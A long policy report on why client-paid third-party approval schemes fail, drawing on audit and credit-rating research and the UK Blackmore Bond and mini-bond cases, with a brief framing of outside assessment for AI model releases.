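# Why third-party sign-off schemes fail, and what that means for approving AI model releases

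## How paid sign-off works and why it can go wrong

Third-party sign-off is an outsider's formal approval, given before something is sold or published, that it meets a standard. Other people rely on that approval. An accountant signs off a company's annual accounts, and investors rely on them when they buy its shares. A rating agency grades a bond, a certifier passes an aircraft part, and in Britain an authorised firm approves an investment advert that an unauthorised firm wants to run. All of these are *approvers*, though they work under different laws, and each has a *client*, the party whose accounts, bond, part or advert needs approval.

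Paid sign-off is common because buyers lack knowledge and governments lack staff. A small shareholder can't go and count the goods in a company's warehouse, and it would be wasteful for ten thousand shareholders each to try. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat has about 20,000 plants to watch. Many of the dirtier ones must send it a yearly report from a private auditor. The paper calls such auditing "ubiquitous" and gives examples including company accounts, food safety, health care, timber, flowers and carbon offsets. The arrangement also costs the state little, since the client usually pays the fee.

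Sign-off schemes differ in many details, but most of what matters is who chooses the approver, who pays it, what exactly the approval covers, and who checks the approver.

In most schemes the client both chooses and pays the approver. This is the *client-pays model*, which Duflo and colleagues describe as the common feature of the markets they list, in which the auditor is "chosen by, paid by, and reports to the audited firm". The client can use the fee to reward an approver. Because it also chooses the approver, it can leave for another one, or search beforehand for the one most likely to say yes, which is called *approver shopping*. A regulator might separate choice from payment by assigning the approver but still billing the client, who then could not threaten to go elsewhere.

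A less obvious problem is that buyers can misunderstand what a sign-off covers, even when the approver does its job properly. An auditor who certifies that accounts "present fairly" a company's financial position is vouching for the accounts, not the company, which may be about to go bust for reasons clearly disclosed in those accounts.

Often nobody checks the approver. Someone able to judge the work would hardly have needed an approver, so mistakes tend to come out only when a bond defaults or a part breaks. The most direct remedy is a *back-check*, in which an independent person repeats some of the approver's work to see whether its report was true. In Gujarat, a second team did this by visiting a random sample of plants unannounced and taking the same readings in the same places.

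### Why a paid approver might stay honest

Lawyers have a theory of why paid sign-off can work. In *Gatekeepers*, Kraakman (1986) asked when the law should impose liability on people who are neither the main wrongdoers nor the main beneficiaries of misconduct but could have stopped it. He was particularly interested in private parties who can disrupt wrongdoing by refusing to cooperate, and he called their exposure *gatekeeper liability*. For example, a company that wants to sell shares on false accounts needs an accountant to sign them. If the accountant refuses, the fraud stops without an official having to discover it. The threat of damages for signing gives the accountant a reason to refuse.

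Kraakman (1998), in *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability*, later wrote that a gatekeeper needs assets to lose and the expertise to spot the problem. Where the misconduct is deliberate, the gatekeeper's effectiveness also depends heavily on how easily the wrongdoer can avoid honest gatekeepers and find one who will approve. So approver shopping was a known weak point from the beginning.

The classic case for paid sign-off rests on both liability and reputation. On this view, a big audit firm has spent decades building a reputation, which allows investors who know nothing about a client to trust its accounts. In *Why do auditors fail?*, Coffee (2019) sets out and then attacks the underlying premise that no rational auditor would risk its reputation for a higher fee from one client.

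The US appeals judge Easterbrook (1990) argued in *DiLeo v. Ernst & Young* that it would be irrational for any partner in an audit firm to join in a client's fraud. Investors who had lost money on Continental Illinois, a bank that taxpayers had kept afloat with some $2 billion, accused its auditor of going along with accounts that hid bad loans. Easterbrook replied that "an accountant's greatest asset is its reputation for honesty", and that two years' audit fees could not come near what the firm would lose if people thought it covered up fraud. The court dismissed the suit because the complaint lacked specific facts. Easterbrook inferred the point about rationality from the firm's incentives, without evidence of how auditors behave.

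Choi (1998) held a milder version of this view in *Market Lessons For Gatekeepers*. In many situations, Choi thought, contracts alone should give certifiers enough reason to screen carefully, though markets may fail. *Intermediaries Revisited* contrasts the theory that repeat business makes certifiers nearly infallible with a record of repeated allegations of laxity and self-dealing against even the most established certifiers.

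### Where the argument gives way

Scholars who favour regulating companies that sell shares do so because they doubt that a company's concern for its reputation will keep it truthful. *Barbarians at the Gatekeepers?* (Partnoy, 2001) argues that the same doubt applies to the company's accountant and bank. Both want to make a profit, and both will weigh the short-term gain from a false statement against the long-term damage if investors find out. Regulation can reduce that damage. Where a rule bars anyone from selling without a certificate, clients will keep buying certificates from an approver that investors no longer trust, because they need one to be allowed to sell.

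Coffee focuses more on who hires the auditor. Investors would like a tough auditor, but managers make the choice and may well prefer a quick, deferential audit. Investors cannot tell a superior audit from a mediocre one, so they cannot reward the better work. An audit firm could then lose business by being known for rigour.

*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) models this dispute. An issuer wants to sell an investment that is equally likely to be good or bad. Good investments never default, and bad ones default with probability p. A rating agency posts its fee, φ, and then gets a private signal about the investment, which is right with probability e. The agency shows the issuer a proposed rating, and the issuer pays only if it publishes the rating. An issuer never publishes a bad rating. If the agency calls the investment good after a bad signal and the investment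 then defaults, investors ignore the agency from then on, and it loses future profits worth ρ.

An agency with a bad signal is therefore comparing a certain fee with an uncertain punishment. The investment really is bad with probability e, and if so it defaults with probability p, so the agency inflates the rating whenever

φ > e × p × ρ

Suppose the agency's signal is right nine times in ten and a bad investment defaults one time in ten. If the agency gives a good rating despite a bad signal, it has a 9% chance of being exposed, so inflating the rating is profitable if the fee exceeds 9% of the agency's expected future earnings.

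In the model, some investors see through an inflated rating, while trusting investors take it at face value. Only the trusting investors will pay extra for a good rating that every issuer gets, so an agency that inflates its ratings can charge issuers a higher fee when more investors are trusting. Bolton and colleagues therefore expect ratings to be most inflated in booms, when more investors are trusting and defaults are rare. They also expect the worst inflation for issuers who bring large or repeat business.

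Competition does not help. Two agencies could give investors two opinions, but investors see only the opinions the issuer chose to buy, and over a broad range of parameter values the market does worse with two agencies than with one. Issuers can shop for good ratings even when no agency lies. In Skreta and Veldkamp's model, which Bolton and colleagues cite, agencies always report truthfully but sometimes err. For example, if five honest approvers each have a 10% chance of passing a bad item by mistake, and their mistakes are independent, a client who tries all five has a 41% chance of getting at least one approval.

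In one respect, the model favors the reputation argument by assuming that investors can work out after every default whether the agency lied. Its inventors call this assumption "somewhat extreme", and a real agency can blame a default on bad luck.

Holding gatekeepers liable also has problems. Tuch (2017), in *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability*, lists the familiar ones: gatekeepers may work harder at escaping blame than at preventing wrongdoing, they depend financially on the clients they monitor, and when several work on one deal, they can leave gaps between them. Partnoy observed that investment banks rarely pay damages for securities fraud, partly because the issuers generally indemnify them. Eckstein and Shapira, in *Compliance Gatekeepers*, want courts to rethink *in pari delicto*, a legal doctrine that blocks negligence claims against outside experts.

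Harsher liability may not solve the problem. Easterbrook warned that if auditors had a duty to inform on clients, even honest clients would withhold documents, and investors would pay more for less oversight. Gadinis and Mangels propose that approvers report mere suspicions to a regulator in return for immunity. Tuch examines their proposal and supports the idea, but argues that a narrow immunity would make the duty to report another burden on approvers, while a broad one would let them report a suspicion and stop investigating.

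### An illustration with numbers

Much of this disagreement is about how large the effects are, which is easier to see with a small model. The model below is original to this report, uses invented numbers, and is simpler than the ratings model.

An approver has in front of it an item that it knows to be bad. If it refuses, there is a chance s that the client leaves, taking with it the fee f for this job and the future fees v that the approver expected to earn. If it passes the item, there is a chance d that somebody finds out, and the approver then loses L in damages, fines and custom from other clients. Passing the bad item pays when

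s(f + v) > dL

In this example, the fee is 10,000, the expected future fees are 90,000 and the loss on exposure is 1,000,000. A client that is free to leave has a 0.8 chance of doing so.

| Case | Expected cost of refusing, s(f + v) | Expected cost of passing, dL | What pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| s = 0.8, d = 2% | 80,000 | 20,000 | Passing the bad item |
| s = 0.8, d = 20% | 80,000 | 200,000 | Refusing it |
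| s = 0, d = 2% | 0 | 20,000 | Refusing it |

In the top row of the table, the approver does better by passing, even though the loss on exposure is ten times all the fees it will ever receive from this client. Easterbrook compared that loss with the fees, but the comparison leaves out the chance that nobody notices. With these figures, the approver does better by passing whenever the chance of detection is below 8%.

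Most of the incentive to pass a client comes from future business. If v were zero, refusing would cost only 8,000, and even a 2% chance of detection would keep the approver honest. One popular reform is an upfront fee that the client owes whatever the verdict. Bolton and colleagues find that, in their model, upfront fees remove the incentive to inflate ratings but do not stop issuers from shopping for them. To address shopping, they would make agencies disclose every rating an issuer requests. In the illustration, an upfront fee removes f but leaves 72,000 of future business at stake, so at a 2% chance of detection the approver still gains more by passing the client. The reform probably needs some limit on the client's power to take its next job elsewhere.

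Each of the four questions affects at least one term in the inequality. Whoever chooses the approver controls s, and the payment arrangement determines whether the client can withhold f and v. A vague or narrow approval reduces L, because the approver can say that the fault lay outside what it approved. The checking determines d, and it can come from sources other than an inspector. Piccolo and Shapiro (2022), in *Credit Ratings and Market Information*, use their own model to show that rating agencies have more reason to be accurate when investors actively trade credit risk after the rating, because the prices make errors easier to see.

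### Bias without dishonesty

In the cases so far, the approver knew that the item was bad, but an approver may well not know. *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review in 1997, argued that biased judgment keeps people from being impartial about organisations that hire, pay and can fire them. It did not accuse auditors of corruption. Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore took the argument further in 2002, after a run of American accounting scandals. According to a summary by Martin, an accounting academic, their article argued that people cannot control their biases even when they try, that very little ambiguity is enough to let bias in, and that forcing auditors to disclose a conflict of interest could make them more biased.

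*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) provides experimental support. In the study, 139 professional auditors at one of the Big Four, the firms that dominate large company audits, judged five deliberately awkward accounting cases. Half read that the company had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. The first group approved the company's accounting 29% of the time and the second 21%. The auditors' own valuations differed in the same direction, but the difference was not statistically significant. The gap in approvals is modest, but the two groups' materials differed by only a few words, and there was no real client or fee. The auditors also had reason to be on their guard, because the consent form carried the words "Auditor independence and bias" and all of them had recently come from Arthur Andersen, the audit firm that shut down after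 its conviction for obstructing justice.

In a second experiment, the researchers put 112 paid volunteers into groups of four, each with a buyer and a seller of a company and an adviser to each. The advisers gave public advice and also wrote private valuations that only the experimenter would see. They earned extra if their private valuation was close to $14 million, the value set by a panel of accounting and finance professors. Sellers' advisers valued the company at $17.6 million on average and buyers' advisers at $9.8 million. Some advisers had a flat fee, some a share in the outcome and some the hope of future business, but Moore and colleagues found no significant difference in bias between them. The advisers knew that their role had influenced them, but not by how much. Sellers' advisers guessed that it had shifted their valuations by $0.89 million, but those valuations were $2.9 million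 above the experts'.

With 56 advisers across six conditions, the experiment could easily have missed an effect of pay, so it is poor evidence that money does not matter. It is better evidence that a flat fee is not enough to prevent bias, since even advisers with nothing to gain took their principal's side. In the illustration, setting s to zero may therefore leave some bias if the approver still thinks of the client as the person it works for. Penalties also become less effective, because they cannot deter a mistake that the approver does not know it is making. A back-check still works, because it finds a false reading whether the cause was greed or wishful thinking.

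### What the illustration leaves out

The inequality leaves out competence and access. An approver that cannot recognise a bad item will pass it whatever its incentives. The client also usually holds the records and controls the premises, so a clean report may mean only that the approver found no problems in what the client chose to show.

The illustration also leaves out the effort that checking takes. An approver whose client can't go elsewhere has no need to please that client, and no need to look carefully unless somebody checks its work. Bolton and colleagues similarly worry that upfront fees may weaken an agency's incentive to invest in accuracy, so they want oversight of its methods. Finally, the illustration counts only mistaken approvals. An approver with a lot to lose and no client to keep will find it safest to refuse anything doubtful, which will hurt people with good products.

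The question now arises for artificial intelligence because companies are releasing models whose dangers neither the public nor most governments can assess themselves. Outside firms are the most likely to do this for them, and the companies releasing the models might choose and pay those firms.

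## The UK rule that let any authorised firm approve an advert

Until February 2024, UK law let an unauthorised firm ask any authorised firm to approve its investment adverts. Section 21 of the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000* forbids anyone, in the course of business, to "communicate an invitation or inducement to engage in investment activity" unless they are authorised or an authorised firm has approved the content. An authorised firm is one that a regulator, usually the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), has judged fit to do regulated business and continues to supervise. It must follow its regulator's rules when it advertises. The Treasury can also create exemptions, for example for adverts that go only to certain kinds of investor. An unauthorised firm that advertises without approval or an exemption commits a crime.

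The ban also applies outside regulated business. A company needs no authorisation to issue bonds in its own name, but it needs an approval or an exemption to advertise them. The approver could therefore be the only regulated firm that had to look at an offer before the public saw it.

HM Treasury's consultation paper *Regulatory Framework for Approval of Financial Promotions* (2020) gives the theory behind this rule. An authorised firm should have the expertise to judge an advert, and the FCA can punish it for approving a bad one. FCA rules required adverts to be "fair, clear and not misleading". In its guidance, the FCA told approvers to check both presentation, such as whether the risk warnings were prominent enough, and substance, such as whether the client could back up the returns it advertised.

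Any authorised firm could approve any advert, so under the Act a mortgage broker could approve one for a property developer's bonds. The client chose the approver and usually paid it a fee. The FCA could not check every advert in advance, so it mostly heard about bad ones from consumers and other firms. It did not have an up-to-date list of the firms approving adverts, as HM Treasury's *Regulatory Framework for Approval of Financial Promotions* (2021) confirmed when the government decided to change the law. The chance that somebody would catch a bad approval, d in the earlier illustration, therefore depended largely on a member of the public recognising a misleading advert and reporting it.

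The FCA had found approvers who took a client's information at face value, and others who never properly assessed whether the client could earn the returns in its advert. The Treasury did not say how many, so these cases don't show how common the problem was. It blamed approvers' lack of expertise, their weak checking and the FCA's limited view of the market. It mentioned the fee that clients pay approvers only in passing, although academic writers focus on it. Some respondents to the consultation worried about conflicts of interest, but their concern was approvers that sold competing products.

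### Blackmore Bond

The best-documented example is Blackmore Bond, a company that started in 2016 and sold *mini-bonds* to fund property development. An investor who buys a mini-bond lends a company money for a set period at a fixed rate of interest, and gets it back only if the company's business goes well enough. Blackmore offered between 6.5% and 10% a year, and its investors could not sell their bonds to anyone else.

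The fullest official account is the FCA's *Complaint to the Financial Conduct Authority regarding Blackmore Bonds PLC* (2025), a letter to investors who had complained about the regulator. It puts the total invested at £47 million. A Treasury minister had earlier told the Commons that about 2,800 people had invested £46 million, an average of about £16,000 each.

Blackmore issued six series of bonds between October 2016 and November 2018. It was never authorised and did not need to be, but it did need an authorised firm to approve its marketing. NCM Fund Services approved the promotions for series 1 to 4, between October 2016 and May 2018. Northern Provident Investments (NPI) approved those for series 5 and 6, between September 2018 and March 2019. The FCA's letter gives no reason for the change of approver.

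The main approved documents were brochures called information memoranda. They warned that investors might lose their money, that interest was not guaranteed, and that the national compensation scheme would not cover losses. They also described a capital guarantee scheme underwritten by insurance firms. According to the FCA, those firms were based in Costa Rica and had no UK authorisation.

Blackmore's memoranda disclosed that up to 20% of the money raised might be spent on raising it. If £20 of every £100 is spent that way, the remaining £80 has to grow by 25% to repay the investor, before any interest. On a three-year bond paying 8% a year, it would have to grow by 55%. Blackmore could increase its returns by borrowing against its properties, and it did mortgage them, but mortgage lenders normally get paid first. A careful reader could have worked most of this out from the memorandum, but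 few people choosing between savings products would have done so.

### The warnings and the collapse

The FCA received its first warning about Blackmore in March 2017, when the company was still issuing its early series of bonds. The Independent's *FCA was warned three years ago about mini-bond firm Blackmore Bond* reports that Paul Carlier, a former currency trader who investigated financial wrongdoing, shared an office building with Amyma, a firm selling the bonds. He heard its salespeople through a glass partition, telling pensioners that returns of 9.9% were "guaranteed". He wrote to the FCA's whistleblowing team, and again a week later when the calls continued. A former Amyma employee told the newspaper that the firm did not cold-call and followed all compliance procedures.

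In April 2017, the FCA opened an investigation into several sellers of investments and added the report about Amyma to it. It closed that investigation in July to avoid prejudicing another agency's inquiry, and handed over what it had. It also told the City of London Police about the Blackmore sales that year, though Brown reports in *FCA* that the regulator later admitted "human error" had kept some of the information from reaching them. Two more consumer reports about Amyma arrived in December 2017, and the FCA started a new enquiry.

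The FCA also closed that case, in March 2018, because an authorised firm called Equity for Growth had given notice that it was appointing Amyma as its *appointed representative*, a status that lets an unregulated firm do regulated business under a regulated firm's responsibility without the FCA vetting it. The FCA passed its information to its supervisors. Amyma's appointment took effect in July 2018, which meant that a second private firm had in effect vouched for part of the Blackmore sales chain.

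The FCA argues that Amyma mattered little because it brought in only about £600,000 of the £47 million. But investors also complained about other sellers' claims. The Independent reports that a marketing firm called Surge took over the sales, that Blackmore was paying its agents 20% commission, and that investors were still hearing about guaranteed returns and protected capital in early 2019.

The approvals themselves came under scrutiny only after another mini-bond issuer, London Capital & Finance, collapsed in January 2019. That March, two years after Carlier's first email, the FCA took action that led NPI to withdraw its approval, so Blackmore could no longer market the bonds. By then Blackmore had issued all six series, and the withdrawal did nothing for people who had already bought them. Blackmore missed its interest payment in October 2019 and went into administration in April 2020.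 It had £906 in the bank (Khan, 2023, *FCA not to take action against Blackmore mini-bond promoters following investigation*), and building had barely started on most of its sites.

### What the FCA concluded about the approvers

The FCA opened an investigation into NPI in January 2020 and one into NCM that September. It looked at how the two firms had made sure the promotions were fair and clear, and at whether NCM had checked Blackmore itself thoroughly enough. Khan reports that the work took 7,330 hours and covered more than 8,000 documents. In December 2023, the FCA told the Commons Treasury Committee that the promotions were "largely accurate" and "contained very relevant risk warnings", and that it would take no action against either approver.

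The FCA cleared the approvers of serious misconduct but did not quite say that they made no mistakes. Radmore's *FCA confirms no action against Blackmore fin prom approvers* summarises the outcome as neither firm having broken the FCA's promotion rules. The FCA itself said only that it found no breaches "sufficiently serious" to justify enforcement. Confidentiality law limits what the FCA can publish, so outsiders cannot see which statements led it to say "largely".

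In February 2020, at NPI's own request, the FCA imposed requirements that stopped the firm from approving any more promotions (FCA, 2021). NPI went into liquidation in August 2021.

In February 2025, the FCA rejected the investors' complaints about its conduct. It held that it had handled the warnings appropriately and that Blackmore's failure, rather than the FCA's actions, had caused the losses. It offered each complainant between £150 and £250 for the delay in replying. The Insolvency Service had examined the collapse and proposed no action, and by then nobody had found criminality by Blackmore or its directors.

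### The objections

Peter Grant, a Scottish National Party MP whose constituent had probably lost £40,000, set out the case against the FCA in a debate in June 2021, before the FCA had reached its conclusions. He took most of his examples from a brochure dated 3 October 2016, the same day as the first information memorandum (Hansard, 2021). The brochure promised "100% asset-backed security" and claimed that Blackmore's parent group had £25 million of assets under management. The group's accounts for that year showed net assets of £2,281. The brochure also told investors there were no fees or charges, while the memorandum had half a page on fees.

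Grant could find no sign that an authorised firm had approved this brochure. If none had, distributing it was a crime. The FCA told him that it "cannot categorically say" whether the document was lawful. Blackmore's chief executive had told The Independent that independent lawyers and regulated compliance firms had signed off its material and verified every statement in it. The FCA may be right about the memoranda and Grant right about the brochure, since these are different documents. Even if an approver checks one document carefully, that doesn't protect anyone from a second document it never sees, or from what a salesman says on the telephone.

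Another of Grant's complaints did concern the memorandum. Blackmore paid £1.4 million in management fees during 2017 to a company its directors owned, and Grant said neither document mentioned this. The Independent, working from the 2017 accounts, put these fees at 5% of investors' money, on top of the 20% commission. With a quarter of the money gone, the rest would have to grow by a third to repay the investors. An investor would almost certainly want to know that, and the FCA has not publicly explained how it weighed the omission.

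One questioner in the FCA's *Annual Public Meeting 2024* (2024) also criticised the guarantee, calling the cover for the first series wholly inadequate and asking whether the FCA had reviewed the authorised broker that arranged it. The FCA replied that it had explored the role of the firms involved where appropriate, and that confidentiality limited what else it could say.

Grant also thought the FCA could have used its powers sooner. It banned the marketing of speculative mini-bonds to most ordinary investors from January 2020, and he estimated that an earlier ban could have prevented up to £26 million of the losses. The minister, John Glen, answered that the FCA cannot have the same responsibilities towards unauthorised firms doing unregulated business. That fairly describes its duties towards Blackmore, but NCM and NPI were authorised, and the FCA was responsible for supervising them.

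### Approving a statement and approving a product

Under section 21, the approver signs off "the content of the communication". An advert can accurately describe a terrible investment, just as a company about to go bust can have clean accounts. Warnings count in the advert's favour, so an advert for a very risky bond can pass if it is frank enough about the risk. By the FCA's own account, this is roughly what happened at Blackmore, where the approved documents were good enough to need no enforcement and investors still lost most or all of their money.

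The FCA's guidance went somewhat beyond an advert's wording. To check whether a developer can plausibly pay 9.9% a year, an approver has to look at the developer's business. But the approver only had to decide whether the advert's claims were supported, not whether anyone should buy the bonds, and a claim qualified by "interest is not guaranteed" needs much less support than a promise.

The rules left that decision to investors, who had to certify that they were wealthy, experienced or putting in no more than 10% of their net assets. The former Amyma employee said all the firm's customers had certified themselves as "sophisticated". Many probably had little idea what they were giving up. According to Radmore, the FCA noted in its 2023 letter that the exemptions for wealthy and sophisticated investors cause harm that it cannot mitigate.

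People involved in selling the bonds could cite the approval as a general assurance. When The Independent asked about misleading claims, Blackmore's chief executive and a spokesperson for Surge pointed out that regulated firms had approved the material.

Blackmore is much better evidence that the standard was too narrow and the supervision too slow than that the fee caused the approvals, which remains unproven. Approvers usually charged their clients, but the FCA has not published what NCM or NPI earned from approving Blackmore's promotions, and there is no public evidence that another approver had turned Blackmore down. There is also no group of approvers paid by someone other than the client to compare them with. The FCA did examine conflicts of interest arising from NPI's fees, but only in NPI's separate role as manager of tax-free savings accounts that could hold such bonds. If the FCA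 is right that the memoranda broadly met the standard, an approver on a government salary might well have passed them too.

### London Capital & Finance and Basset & Gold

People often mention London Capital & Finance (LCF), the best-known mini-bond failure, together with Blackmore, but LCF didn't need an outside approver because it was an authorised firm and section 21 let it issue its own adverts. Dame Elizabeth Gloster, a retired judge, investigated the FCA's handling of LCF and reported in 2020 that the firm had raised over £237 million from 11,625 bondholders. In December 2018 the FCA visited LCF unannounced, partly over the accuracy of its promotions, and then barred it from issuing or approving any more. LCF went into administration the following month. Its administrators later estimated that bondholders might get back as little as 25% of their money.

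LCF's authorisation had little to do with its bonds. It obtained a consumer credit licence in 2012 and came under the FCA in 2014, when the FCA took over consumer credit. In Gloster's view, issuing the bonds was not a regulated activity. Yet investors took comfort from the firm's status. One, who put a six-figure sum into LCF and Blackmore, told The Independent that the FCA's accreditation first attracted them to LCF. LCF paid no outside approver, and the result was worse than at Blackmore because nobody outside the firm had to read the adverts before they went out.

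Gloster concluded that the FCA had failed to scrutinise LCF's business adequately, missed red flags and responded poorly to information from outsiders. These findings carry more weight than the FCA's account of how it handled Blackmore, because Gloster's team reviewed more than 45,000 documents and interviewed current and former FCA staff, whereas the FCA's complaints department judged the Blackmore complaints. That department is separate from the teams it was judging, and complainants can appeal to an independent commissioner, but it is still part of the FCA.

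Basset & Gold's two companies issued mini-bonds as appointed representatives, and three authorised firms approved their promotions at different times. Each firm was responsible for the companies' conduct as well as their adverts, which on paper is a heavier responsibility than a section 21 approver had. One of the firms, B&G Finance, appears to have had links to the issuers. The FCA has upheld complaints about how it authorised B&G Finance and supervised all three companies, and has apologised for failing to consider what it knew about them as a whole. It refused to pay for investors' losses, saying its mistakes had not caused them.

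Clients change suppliers for many reasons, so neither a series of three approvers nor Blackmore's move from NCM to NPI proves approver shopping. The FCA has published nothing to show that an approver refused either issuer, though with no list of approvers it would have struggled to notice a refusal.

The FCA eventually dealt with mini-bonds by restricting the product. In January 2021 it made permanent its temporary ban on mass-marketing speculative mini-bonds to the general public, however well the adverts were worded. Most other investments stayed under the approval system, and since February 2024 authorised firms have needed specific permission from the FCA to act as approvers.

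## The UK gateway of 2024 and what it left unchanged

Before deciding in 2021 that the FCA should vet approvers, the Treasury had proposed two ways of doing it. It could ban every authorised firm from approving other companies' adverts and let the FCA lift the ban for firms that passed an assessment, known as the *gateway*. Or it could make approval a *regulated activity*, meaning financial business that a firm may do only with specific permission. The Treasury chose the ban. A large majority of the 26 responses favoured a gateway, and slightly more of them preferred the ban to the second option because it seemed less onerous. The Treasury disliked the second option because a firm would be doing regulated business when it approved another company's advert but not when it issued its own. The choice has affected where investors can complain.

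Parliament created the gateway in the Financial Services and Markets Act 2023. The FCA's *Introducing a gateway for firms who approve financial promotions* (PS23/13, 2023) sets out the details. Existing firms that applied between 6 November 2023 and 6 February 2024 could carry on approving adverts until the FCA decided their case. Since 7 February 2024, any other authorised firm has needed permission before approving anything, unless an exemption applies.

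The FCA justified the change partly by reporting that authorised firms amended or withdrew 8,582 promotions in 2022 after it intervened, against 573 in 2021. The rise doesn't show that approvers had got worse. The count includes adverts that authorised firms issued for themselves, which the gateway doesn't cover, and the rise probably owes more to how hard the FCA was looking than to any change in the adverts. The FCA admitted in the same document that it lacked the data to say how common harm from approved adverts was. Its better evidence came from individual cases. It had restricted the approval work of a number of firms, and it had nine live enforcement investigations into approvals.

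### What an approver has to show

An applicant pays £5,000 and names the types of product whose adverts it wants to approve. It must have staff who understand those products, enough resources for the number of adverts it expects to handle, proper records and a procedure for withdrawing an approval. It must also explain on the application form how it will check that a client's proposition is genuine and commercially viable, and whether fees or commissions could stop an investment from earning its advertised return. The FCA can refuse permission or grant it for fewer products than the firm wanted. Under the FCA Handbook's *SUP 6A Permission to approve financial promotions*, it can also cancel a permission later, for instance if the firm has not used it for 12 months.

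One respondent objected that if approvers had to judge whether a business could work, the public might take their approval as a recommendation to invest. The FCA replied that approvers judge only whether the advert's claims are realistic, a distinction that may mean little to someone reading the advert.

The approver also needs to understand only the type of investment, not the business behind it. In the FCA's example, a firm approving an advert for unlisted shares must know about unlisted shares but needs no expertise in farming or mining if that is what the company does. An approver may therefore have to judge the viability of a business in an industry it doesn't know. The FCA's guidance sometimes lets it rely on work by independent advisers, but those advisers usually work for the client too.

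Since February 2023, the FCA Handbook's *COBS 4.10 Approving and confirming compliance of financial promotions* has also required approvers to monitor an advert for as long as it runs and to withdraw approval if it stops complying with the rules. Every three months, they must get a written statement from the client that nothing material has changed. In *Strengthening our financial promotion rules for high risk investments, including cryptoassets*, the FCA explains that it wanted to end a "once and done" approach to approval. Adverts likely to reach ordinary investors must carry the approver's name and the date of approval. These rules don't cover sales calls, because approvers may not approve promotions made by telephone or in person.

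### The exemptions

The FCA's *Approving financial promotions* lists three situations in which an authorised firm needs no permission:

- It can approve adverts prepared by its appointed representatives, if they relate to regulated activities that the representatives carry on under its responsibility.
- It can approve adverts prepared by unauthorised companies in its own corporate group.
- It can approve its own adverts for an unauthorised firm to communicate.

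The exemption for group companies is hard to defend if the worry is an approver's incentives, since a company has more reason to say yes to its own subsidiary than to an unrelated paying client. Somebody suggested to the Treasury that the exemption be removed, but the Treasury kept it. The FCA can still restrict a firm's exempt approvals by other means.

The gateway also does not cover authorised firms that issue their own adverts, as London Capital & Finance did. Some respondents told the Treasury that this gap would make the reform ineffective.

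### What approvers must report

The FCA now has a list of approvers, because its public register shows which firms have permission. The FCA Handbook's *SUP 16.31 Financial promotion approval reporting* requires each approver to report every six months how many promotions it approved and of what types, how many complaints it received about them, and how much it earned from approvals.

Approvers must notify the FCA sooner about riskier products. They have seven days to send it a copy of any promotion they approve for a cryptoasset or a *non-mass-market investment*, a category that includes speculative mini-bonds. If ordinary investors are likely to see the promotion, the approver must also give the size of the offer and the highest return advertised. For any product, the approver has seven days to report that it has withdrawn an approval, or approved changes to an advert, because of a *notifiable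 concern*, which is a concern that the advert could harm consumers or a doubt about the client's integrity.

The FCA originally wanted notice of every approval. Of the 23 responses to this proposal, 43% disagreed and 39% agreed. One firm said it approved about 60 promotional items a week, and five respondents doubted that the FCA could review the notices as fast as they arrived. The FCA then limited the requirement to the products it considered most dangerous. Even the narrower rule is an improvement. If it had applied to Blackmore Bond, the FCA would have received the first information memorandum in October 2016, five months before anyone warned it about the sales.

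The six-monthly report has no line for refusals, and the seven-day rule covers only approvals and changes to them. The FCA says that an approver should consider reporting an advert it turned down because the product seemed illegitimate. A client rejected by one approver can try another, and the FCA may never hear of the refusal. The gateway has no equivalent of the disclosure rule that Bolton and colleagues wanted for credit ratings.

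### Where investors can complain

The Financial Ombudsman Service settles disputes between consumers and financial firms. Firms have to let it decide complaints within its *compulsory jurisdiction*, which covers regulated activities and work ancillary to them. The Treasury decided not to make approval a regulated activity, so an investor who loses money after reading a misleading approved advert generally cannot take the approver to the ombudsman.

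The FCA decided not to extend the jurisdiction to approvals. It argued that the change would add little protection and might give consumers unrealistic hopes of compensation, and that leaving the jurisdiction unchanged would help keep enough approvers in business. Of the 19 respondents on this point, 90% agreed, but most respondents to the consultation came from the industry, which had an obvious interest in the outcome. The Financial Services Consumer Panel, which advises the FCA on behalf of consumers, strongly disagreed. It thought consumers with a valid complaint should have a route to redress when an approver was at least partly responsible for their losses.

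The FCA said it would consider using its own powers to get compensation for people if an approval had caused significant harm. That leaves the decision with the regulator, which has already turned out badly for Blackmore's investors. The ombudsman would have made it more expensive for an approver to pass a bad advert, and its cases would have given the FCA another way to find out about bad adverts.

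### The results so far

The FCA published the first outcomes in October 2025, in reply to a freedom of information request. Of the 107 firms that applied in the first window, it had approved 75 and rejected one. Another 30 had withdrawn, and one was still waiting. A further 27 firms had applied since 7 February 2024, and 17 of them had permission. No firm had lost its permission.

In total, 92 of 134 applicants had succeeded, or about 69%. The number of approvers could be a little higher, because the reply counts only firms that were already authorised when they applied. The FCA had expected between 47 and 100 applicants before the gateway opened, so the warnings that hardly anyone would find it worthwhile were wrong. But nobody knows how many firms approved adverts under the old rules, so it is impossible to say how many stopped.

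Of the first 107 applicants, the FCA rejected one and 30 withdrew, which suggests that the gateway was more than a rubber stamp. A firm that expects the FCA to refuse has good reason to withdraw first, since the FCA can publish its refusals. Other firms may have decided that the business wasn't worth the paperwork. The FCA did not say why firms withdrew, or how many successful firms received a narrower permission than they asked for. The gateway stopped about a quarter of the first applicants if nearly all of the 30 withdrew under pressure, and about 15% if only half did.

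The lack of cancellations is even harder to interpret. It could mean that the FCA chose its approvers well, wasn't looking closely, or preferred milder measures. After some 20 months, it may also have been too early for cancellations. The FCA had said it would judge the gateway partly by its investigations of approvers and by complaints about approved adverts. The 2025 reply gives totals for all FCA investigations but doesn't separate those involving approvers.

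Better evidence came on 27 May 2026 (Regulation Tomorrow, *FCA review of financial promotion approvers finds some firms need to raise standards*, 2026). The FCA had examined ten approvers working for buy-now-pay-later, crowdfunding and corporate finance firms, and sampled the promotions they had approved. According to the FCA's *Review of financial promotion approvers finds some firms need to raise standards*, the strongest firms made sure that every promotion was accurate, clear and reached the right audience. Others had approved claims without evidence, let ordinary investors see promotions meant for professionals, or relied on third-party templates instead of doing proper checks. One firm had to carry out a remediation exercise, and some websites are now closed to retail customers.

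The review was a kind of back-check, and it found faults that look much like those the FCA had described before the reform. These firms had presumably satisfied the FCA that they had the staff and procedures to approve promotions, but some then did it badly. The FCA did not say how many of the ten were at fault, how it chose them or how many promotions it read, so the review can't show whether approvals are better than in 2019.

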